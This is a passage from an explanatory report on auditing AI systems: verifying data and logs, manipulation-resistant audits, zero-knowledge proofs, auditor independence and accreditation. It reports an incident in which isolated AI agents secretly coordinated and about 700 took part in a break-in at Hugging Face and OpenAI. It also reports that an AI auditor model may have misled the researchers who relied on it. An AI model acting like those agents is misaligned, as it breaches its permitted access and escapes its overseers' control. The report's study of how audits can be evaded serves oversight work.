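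The damage to published findings varied. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) had to add a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that their results covered only half of US users. In *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. Their main finding held. The dataset still overstated the share of fake news on Facebook because it left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, but by a factor of about three instead of four.

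One researcher apparently worried that Facebook was deliberately undermining the research. But the error made Facebook look worse than it was, at least on this measure, so an honest mistake seems more likely.

### Comparing the company's data with what people saw

Giglietto had to rely on Facebook's own public figures. A stronger check is to collect examples from real users and look for them in the company's data. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, did this with about 260,000 videos from the viewing histories of people who had donated their data:

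1. They requested information on every video through TikTok's official research tool, which returned nothing for 70,239 of them.
2. They visited TikTok's public site to see which of those videos still existed. About 36% were deleted or private.
3. They requested the missing videos again in new batches and then one at a time, because a deleted video in a batch could stop the tool from returning others. This recovered another 18%.
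4. They looked for patterns in the remaining 46%, which were public but unavailable to researchers.

Without steps 2 and 3, the researchers would have reported that 27% of the videos were missing, instead of about one in eight. Some of the missing videos came from Canadian creators, whom TikTok openly excludes, and a similar share were adverts. TikTok's own company videos were also missing, and the researchers found no explanation for many of the others.

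*Platforms' Research API Data Access* describes a similar comparison that used test accounts during two election campaigns. Up to about half of the posts shown to the accounts were unavailable through the official research tools. The researchers queried Meta's tool at least four months after collecting the Instagram posts, so deletions could account for some of the missing ones. Even available posts could lack much of their information. Instagram sent 236 pieces of information about one post to the user's browser, but researchers could get only 100 of them through Meta's tool.

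An auditor of a CV-screening tool could ask recent applicants to share the decisions they received, then check whether those decisions appear in the employer's export. If some are missing, the export is incomplete, and the auditor has to find out why. Even if all of them appear, the export could still omit decisions about applicants who didn't volunteer.

### Repeat tests, version records and logs

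A company that knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it, so an auditor can resubmit some of the same CVs later, without notice, through an ordinary customer account. Some tools return slightly different results each time, so the auditor should first submit the same CV twice through one account to measure the normal variation. A much larger difference than this between the official and unannounced tests shows that the system has changed or that the company treats the auditor differently. Matching results are reassuring only for the CVs the auditor resubmitted, and only if the company didn't recognise the second account.

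Repeat tests can also distinguish a lasting fault from a temporary one. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues checked ten missing TikTok videos every day for a month, and most stayed unavailable. They post the results on a public dashboard, partly because they know of no record of TikTok's changes to its tool.

A version record lists what changed in a system and when. An auditor can check it with a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The auditor records the hashes of the model, its settings and the data at the start, then calculates them again later. If the hashes match, the files almost certainly haven't changed.

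A matching hash doesn't show that the file was correct in the first place. The erroneous Facebook data would have passed a daily hash check for two years if nobody had changed it. A match also doesn't show that the vendor uses that model for real applicants, so the auditor also needs to inspect the live system. Bailey and colleagues could use the Facebook data only on Facebook's servers and kept no copy of earlier versions, so they couldn't verify what Facebook had changed. Old hashes would have shown that the data had changed, but the researchers would have needed copies or a reliable change record to see how.

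The most direct evidence usually comes from *production logs*, the records a system makes as it handles real cases. For a CV tool, the auditor could:

1. compare the number of log entries with a separate count, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants
2. choose entries at random, without letting the company pick them
3. run the stored CVs through the supplied model and see whether the scores match
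4. start from some real applicants and look for their entries in the log

Step 3 checks whether the logged scores came from the supplied model, and step 4 can reveal missing entries. If a different version of the model produced 1% of the scores, a random sample of 300 entries would include at least one of those scores about 95% of the time. The auditor would notice only if the two versions scored one of those CVs differently.

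A company could also edit its logs before the auditor arrives. A *hash chain* makes this harder because each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But the company could rebuild the whole chain unless the auditor has saved a recent hash where the company can't alter it. Even with a saved hash, the auditor can't use the chain to detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

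### What an auditor can guarantee if the company adapts

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies the worst case for an auditor, in which the company receives all the test questions at once and knows they come from an audit. The company can then alter its answers to the auditor without changing its customers' results.

Queries alone can't rule out that a company gives fair answers only to the auditor. Such a company can produce the same responses as one that is fair to everyone, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor can measure the fairness of the answers it receives, but must assume that real applicants get the same treatment to extend that result to them.

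The auditor therefore needs some prior knowledge of what honest answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that public knowledge isn't enough, because a company that knows the auditor's standard can choose answers that look both fair and honest, if any exist.

An earlier paper, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), considers a company that declares its model type before the audit. The declaration can reduce the number of queries the auditor needs, but the paper leaves open whether practical methods can withstand manipulation. A very flexible type of model could reproduce every answer already given to the auditor and still treat other applicants differently.

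Private data with known correct answers is more useful. Suppose an auditor has 500 men's CVs and 500 women's CVs, along with confidential expert verdicts on who is qualified. The real tool selects 250 men and 200 women and disagrees with the experts on 110 of the 1,000 CVs, or 11%. If the company hides the gap by changing 50 women's rejections to acceptances, there are two extreme cases:

- The experts also rejected all 50 women. Disagreement rises to 16%, which looks suspicious if honest tools usually disagree with experts on 10% to 12% of CVs. If honest tools range from 10% to 20%, it proves nothing.
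- The experts considered all 50 women qualified. Disagreement falls to 6%, and the altered answers look better than the real ones.

This method depends on the experts' verdicts also showing a gap between men and women. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an auditor whose private data shows no gap has zero chance of catching a company that changes as few answers as possible. In that case, making the answers more equal also brings them closer to the auditor's data.

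In further tests of the method on US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could typically hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. More test data solved the problem when the task was to recognise smiling faces, because honestly trained models all did about equally well, so altered answers stood out. In the other three tests, part of the gap stayed hidden even with 5,000 records.

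A real auditor can often do better by sending questions gradually through ordinary accounts, so that the questions are harder to recognise as part of an audit. Seeing inside the model also helps, as Goyal and colleagues found in their manipulation experiment.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A company may be willing to prove that its model passed a test but not to hand the model over. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. It usually starts with a *commitment*, which is like a sealed envelope in that nobody else can read the contents and the company can't swap them later.

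Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, built a system of this kind for fairness audits. For a CV tool, it would work like this:

1. The company commits to the model's weights.
2. The auditor and the company use summary statistics about applicants, such as the difference between men's and women's average years of experience and how far individuals can be from their group's average.
3. The company calculates a fairness score from the weights and the statistics, and produces a proof that the calculation is correct.
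4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment.

The auditor learns the score and the model's general structure, including the number and size of its layers, but not the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost on a laptop, using a single processor core:

| Weights in the model | Time to create the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 808,000 | 3.5 seconds | 412 MB | 0.5 seconds |
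| 25 million | 51 seconds | 648 MB | 3 seconds |
| 47 million | 343 seconds | 1,175 MB | 16 seconds |

This is quick for an annual audit, but the proof doesn't show that the company uses the committed model on real applicants. To show that, the company would need a further proof for each decision. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove a single output of a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 applicants would need about 100 days of computing.

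### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The fairness score in FairZK is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap. The real gap can't be more than 1, or 100 percentage points, but every score that Zhang and colleagues report for their test models is above 1. One neural network trained on income data had a real gap of 0.095 and a score of 57. Another with the same structure had a gap of 0.007 and a score of 55. Proofs of both scores would be valid, but they wouldn't narrow the possible range of either gap.

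Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose but argue that the score is still useful for comparing models with the same structure, since lower scores went with smaller gaps in their tests. But the two networks above show that the score can change very little even when the real gap almost disappears.

Many other systems prove how a model performs on a particular set of records, which can mislead if the set is poorly chosen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that knows the records in advance can train a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere. One of the paper's models could pass an audit requiring 99% accuracy but was right only about 30% of the time on new records of the same kind. Others had almost no gap between groups in the audit and a gap close to the maximum afterwards. Standard statistical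 comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal the problem.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published proof systems and judged six at least partly vulnerable, though the cryptography wasn't broken. In several cases, the papers either didn't say when the company would see the audit data or suggested using public datasets.

The remedy is mostly to fix the order of the steps. The company first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh records at random, and only then does the company produce the proof. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of no more than 5%. With 10,000 fresh records, the auditor can set the pass mark at 7% and be confident that a model that passes has a true error rate of at most 9%. With 40,000 records, the pass mark falls to 6% and the upper limit on the true error rate falls to 7%. In both cases, the chance of passing a model above the upper limit,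 or failing one that meets the 5% target, is at most 0.1%.

Even fresh records have to be representative of the people the tool will judge, and the metric has to match the harm. For example, a proof that a CV tool recommends men and women at nearly equal rates would not reveal the first-page problem described earlier.

### Monitoring between audits

Even a perfect audit describes the system at only one time. Suppose an employer has its tool audited every January, as New York's yearly requirement allows, and the vendor introduces a fault in February. If 1,000 people apply each month, about 11,000 could go through the faulty version before the next audit. The results can also change without an update if a new job advert attracts different applicants.

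*Continuous monitoring* means measuring the live system regularly, for example by calculating selection rates every week and repeating a set of tests after each update. It can reveal a new problem within weeks, but it also produces false alarms. An employer that tests for a gap every week at the usual 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the tool is perfectly fair. Combining several weeks of data before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but delay warnings about real problems.

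Cryptographic proofs can also be part of monitoring. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes OATH, a system in which the company commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a chosen dataset, with checks continuing while the model is in use. According to Zhang and colleagues, OATH cuts the number of decisions that need a proof from a million to 7,600, but would still take an estimated 115 days for a model with 42.5 million weights. FairZK is far faster, but only because it doesn't examine decisions.

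Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to audits on request than to a constant stream of decisions. For live systems, they describe an approach that requires less computation: the company proves a random sample of decisions and records the rest in a hash chain. This gives the auditor a statistical guarantee instead of a proof for every applicant.

If the company runs the monitoring itself, the auditor has to check the results like any other evidence the company supplies. The auditor should also keep drawing test cases that the company hasn't seen.

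## Who appoints, pays and controls the auditor

An auditor also needs a reason to run all these checks. Unannounced tests take time, and a company that chooses its own auditor may not rehire one that finds problems. People tend to call an auditor either independent or not, but independence has at least six parts, and an auditor can easily have some without the others:

| Part of independence | How it can tilt an honest audit of a CV tool |
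|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The vendor hires the auditor whose usual method suits its tool |
| Who pays | The auditor gives a regular client the benefit of the doubt on close calls |
| Who sets the scope | The contract covers the "recommended" label and leaves out the order of the candidates |
| Who controls access | The vendor supplies the records that are easiest to export |
| Who can block publication | Clean audits come out and the others stay private |
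| What other business the two do | The auditor checks a fix that its own consultants designed |

A vendor that chooses its own auditor can get a favorable result without anyone lying. Suppose five auditors make slightly different but defensible choices about which applicants to count, and would report impact ratios of 0.74, 0.77, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.85 for the same tool. A vendor that asks all five about their methods can hire the one that would report 0.85. If a regulator picked one of the five at random, the tool would have a 40% chance of meeting the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80.

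Local Law 144 disqualifies an auditor with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. Platforms also choose and pay the firms that audit them under the Digital Services Act.

### The Gujarat experiment

The closest causal evidence on who appoints and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that began there in 1996. Each year, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times and sent pollution readings to the state regulator.

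The rules looked fairly strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

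The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

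Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The old reports were especially inaccurate on particulates, a harmful air pollutant. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit when 59% did.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

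Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so it didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat readings alone wouldn't stop a plant from rehiring a lenient auditor, and randomly assigning auditors to plants would do little on its own if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right, but it doesn't come from the experiment's randomized comparison.

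### What carries over to AI

In most paid AI audits, as in Gujarat, the company picks and pays the auditor. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that certification rules and the threat of losing a licence don't fix this conflict of interest if hardly anyone checks the auditor's work.

But a pollution reading has a right answer that another laboratory can check. Some AI audits come close. A second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same applicant records, so random repeat audits would probably work well for Local Law 144. They would catch wrong arithmetic and missing rows but not a badly chosen scope, because the second auditor would use the same scope and get the same unhelpful result.

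Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters. Its files on the sampled plants record 4,269 actions after 8,627 inspections, from warning letters to orders to cut off electricity. New York City, by contrast, sets no minimum impact ratio, so more truthful audits there might not make employers change their tools.

Random assignment is meaningful only when there are enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, which was enough. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and most of them already know the companies that develop them well.

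The Gujarat experiment dealt mostly with crude misreporting, so it is weaker evidence about auditors who sincerely come to see things the client's way. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, paying auditors for accuracy may do less to improve their judgement calls than to prevent invented readings.

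### The lesson from financial auditing

Financial auditors have had this problem for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over to another partner after five years, and a client must generally wait a year before hiring someone from its audit team as a top finance executive.

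The company still chooses and pays its auditor. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

Who pays still seems to matter in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Gujarat results.

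AI audits modelled on financial audits, such as Lam and colleagues' criterion audit, are likely to have this weakness too. Bans on side business are relatively easy to write into law, but they don't remove the main conflict of interest.

### HireVue and Pymetrics

Two disputed hiring audits from about 2020 show how much depends on the scope in the contract.

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces and that it had been audited by ORCAA, an outside firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted the audit as finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

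Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected in the magazine *Fast Company* that the audit didn't support such a broad claim. It covered one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It left out facial analysis and predictions of employee performance, which had drawn much of the criticism.

HireVue had named the audited use in its announcement and called it representative. It also said that analysing faces added little once its software got better at analysing language, which is a reasonable excuse for not auditing a feature it was dropping. ORCAA generally holds that an algorithm can only be judged in a particular use, so a narrow scope fits its method. The audit may well have been accurate about early-career assessments. The problem was that HireVue used it to reassure people about its assessments in general.

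Pymetrics sold computer games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. It compared applicants' results with those of an employer's successful staff. It paid a team at Northeastern University for an audit. The team included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who had earlier gone to court for the right to test hiring websites uninvited.

The team got access to the source code and data. It checked whether Pymetrics did what it had promised, especially whether its models met the four-fifths benchmark before employers used them, and found that it did. The team didn't test whether people who do well at the games also do well at the job, and a tool that chose applicants at random would normally pass the same fairness test.

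The sociologist Mona Sloane, in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* (2021), criticised audits of this kind for leaving a tool's basic assumptions unexamined. Others objected that Pymetrics had paid for the audit and that its employees had co-authored the resulting paper. The academics replied that they had disclosed the payment, stated the audit's limits and secured the right to publish whatever they found. These safeguards are stronger than those in most contracted audits. Pymetrics defended its games by pointing to the comparison with successful staff, but the auditors hadn't been asked to check whether this worked.

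### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The trade-off between access and independence is easy to see at AI laboratories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six-day inquiry, mentioned earlier, into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two of the three researchers worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from another non-profit, Redwood Research.

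They saw material no outsider could have seen, including about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The terms gave OpenAI a lot of control:

- **Scope:** OpenAI chose the dates and added one of the seven agreed questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The inquiry didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
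- **Access:** Besides being unable to query the main model, the researchers couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for it.
- **Publication:** METR could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR says that, except where the report notes it, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.
- **Payment:** METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

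OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set of 1,196. The researchers then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check because it didn't rely on OpenAI's word that the data was complete.

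METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but an unpaid evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has some of the same incentives as a paid one that hopes to be rehired.

### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with some of the access that employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is hard to dispute, though Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit if the argument were accepted.

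Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a team from METR. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes more of the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details.

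| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Depends on the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
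| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

On these terms, METR has wider access at Anthropic than Apollo and Transluce have at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

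An auditor's right to publish can make a practical difference. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had read the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was true, but only someone with access to the private figures could have shown how little it conveyed.

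*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but the comparison is weak on one important point, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

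An auditor's other business can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the consulting firm Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it could lose consulting work if it found that a popular model was unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

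Goyal and colleagues describe a range with a few embedded evaluators who have a lot of access at one end, and many outside auditors who have more independence but less access at the other. It makes sense to have both, since an outsider who needs nothing from the company can say things that an embedded evaluator might hesitate to say.

### When AI does the auditing

METR's researchers had six days to analyze over a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

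An AI auditor can have the same blind spots as the system it audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula to describe the risk. If the audited system misses a fault with probability *p*A, the auditor misses it with probability *p*B, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = pA pB + r √[ pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB) ].

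Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of faults. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 12%. If *r* is 1, both miss 20%, and the auditor adds nothing. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square root, apparently by mistake. Without it, the answer at *r* = 1 would be about 6.6%, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.)

Correlation between AI auditors limits the benefit of adding more. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, *n* auditors are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. At *r* = 0.5, even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, so buying from different vendors doesn't solve the problem.

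They propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the AI auditor shares with the audited system | How far the evidence can be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the provider could rewrite |
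| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with outside witnesses, which reveal later changes |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component | Records from secure hardware or a similar source, which also make invented entries detectable |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 if it used the auditee's model and relied on the system's own account.

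Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how well different audits would find and report faults that the audited system had missed. In the worst case, an outside firm that used the auditee's model family on tamper-evident records would catch 8.9% of them. An internal team that used unrelated technology and the most secure records would catch 51.6%.

These figures come from a model with assumed values, not from real audits. For example, the researchers assumed that internal teams report 60% of the faults they find and outside firms 90%. They also assumed that when an AI auditor comes from the same model family as the audited system, 90% of its misses share a cause with that system. The model leaves out false alarms and faults that human auditors find for themselves. It still supports the modest conclusion that hiring an outside firm achieves little if the firm's AI fails in the same places.

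The overall grade can also be misleading. The internal team above gets a 1, while an audit with a 2 in all three respects catches fewer faults in the worst case, 45.8%. Auditors should therefore report all three grades. For a CV tool, they could avoid much of the problem by using ordinary code to count who got selected and AI only for work that needs it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
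|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The auditee no longer pays the auditor directly | The auditee may still choose the auditor |
| Random assignment | The auditee can't pick a lenient auditor | It needs plenty of qualified auditors without conflicts |
| Rotation | The auditor has less to lose by upsetting a client it must soon leave | A reputation for leniency still attracts the next client |
| Cooling-off periods | The auditor has less reason to please a possible future employer | They shrink an already small pool of experts |
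| Public auditors | The auditee neither chooses nor pays | Governments may lack staff, legal powers or political will |

Rotating auditors seems to be a weak safeguard on its own, since Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same client when 29% of audits contained false readings. Public auditors aren't necessarily reliable either. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because people thought government inspections had failed. Public auditors are better placed to audit government systems, where audit offices can often compel cooperation.

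The Gujarat package seems the best model for auditing hiring tools. Suppose a city has 200 tools to audit each year and a proper audit costs $20,000. A levy of $24,000 per tool would pay for all the audits and for repeating one in five. The city would assign auditors at random and publish a fixed scope, so that vendors couldn't negotiate to have awkward parts left out. It would also need to exclude auditors who had advised the vendor, and to act on bad results.

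Random assignment would achieve much less for the leading AI companies because there are so few evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead recommends mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. These steps are sensible, but an evaluator whose access depends on an invitation would still have to worry about being invited back. A legal right to enter and to publish would remove that worry, but the 2026 agreements did not give one to METR or OpenAI's other assessors.

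## Qualifying and supervising auditors

An auditor with no ties to the company can still be bad at the job. New York City's hiring law bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest but doesn't require them to show they are competent, so someone who has never studied statistics could sign a bias audit.

Much more stands behind a financial auditor's signature. In the United States, certified public accountants have to pass an exam, work under supervision and get a state licence. They follow written auditing standards. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. Regulators can fine auditors or bar them from the work, and investors can sometimes sue over a false opinion. AI auditing has only parts of this:

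| Behind a US financial auditor's signature | AI auditing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training, with an exam and supervised work | No common qualification, and mostly learning on the job |
| Standards for carrying out an audit | An international standard for certifying AI management systems, and competing methods for most other audits |
| Licence or accreditation | Accreditation or official approval for some certifiers, and a California registry due by 2029 |
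| Inspection of the auditor's work | Checks on accredited certifiers, and few on anyone else |
| Liability for a bad audit | Contracts and general law, with little experience of how courts would apply them |

### The field in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) was the first broad survey of AI auditors. It describes the field before New York's hiring audits began. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, received 152 survey replies and interviewed ten leading figures.

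The finding that only 7% of auditors follow a standardised framework, mentioned earlier, comes from this survey. Some of its other results:

- Of 43 auditors who were asked for a link to their audit process, seven gave a link to any documentation and four to audit results.
- 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation didn't make.
- 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, though they disagreed on whether to include low-stakes systems.
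- 82% wanted the law to require some disclosure of the results.
- 75 respondents put formal accreditation of auditors last in a list of 13 regulatory priorities.

Only 56 of the 152 respondents had personally taken part in an audit. The paper sometimes describes the 95% as agreement among auditors, but its chart covers all respondents, including many researchers and advocates. At least 90 respondents were in the United States, and almost none were in Africa, Asia or South America.

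The low ranking for accreditation means only that people wanted other things more; they may not have opposed it. The researchers recommend considering it. When they asked respondents who the best auditors were, everyone whom several respondents named had published at least one audit, so published work seems to have served as an informal qualification.

An exam might not show whether an auditor can recognise when a narrow audit could amount to gaming. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, told the researchers she feared that some technically competent people in AI ethics were too naive to recognise this.

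### Accreditation, an oversight board and incident reports

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed older audit systems for lessons, from company accounts to food safety and nursing homes. In every one where the audited organisation chose and paid an outside auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. Accreditation can give a regulator some power over private auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw it from an auditor who certified a food supplier later linked to an outbreak.

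They make three main proposals for AI:

1. **Accreditation.** A professional organisation would train and accredit auditors, including people from public interest groups, law firms and newsrooms.
2. **An oversight board.** A public agency or separate public-interest body would monitor auditors, set expectations for scope and method, and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also vet auditors before they got access to a company's systems.
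3. **Incident reporting.** A national database would collect complaints about algorithms, so that auditors could concentrate on systems that attracted repeated reports.

The evidence for training is fairly good. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

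Inspecting auditors also seems to help. One study found that firms open to inspection by the accounting board did better audits than firms it wasn't allowed to inspect. Most of the firms it couldn't inspect were foreign and may have differed in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than the trial. Another study found that inspections pushed lower-quality auditors out of the market.

The case for government licensing is weaker. Several studies found that changing licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality, and another found that stricter licensing of dentists didn't improve patients' results. Licensing also tends to reduce the number of people offering a service. This is one reason Raji and colleagues prefer professional accreditation, at least while demand for AI audits is growing.

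Incident reports are useful, but they can underrepresent some groups. Complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' results at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad street conditions, and a database of AI complaints could have the same gap.

The researchers concede that their evidence is selective and that the parts of an audit system may depend on one another. For instance, an oversight board would achieve little if companies could still refuse its auditors access.

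### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

Accreditation already exists for one kind of AI audit, the certification of a company's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard for the certifiers is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems, such as those for quality or information security.

Under the general standard, a certifier can't advise a client on setting up its management system and then certify it. The certifier must check the client at least once a year and repeat the full assessment every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how to calculate the time an audit needs. Without a rule on audit time, a certifier could win clients by offering a quick, cheap visit.

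National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers by reviewing their procedures and records and observing some of their audits. They can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation if its work is poor. They also assess one another under international agreements.

The accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers resembles the supervision of accountants more closely than anything else in AI auditing does, but a certifier can generally operate without it. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore check whether the certifier is accredited, by whom, and for what.

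### California's two laws

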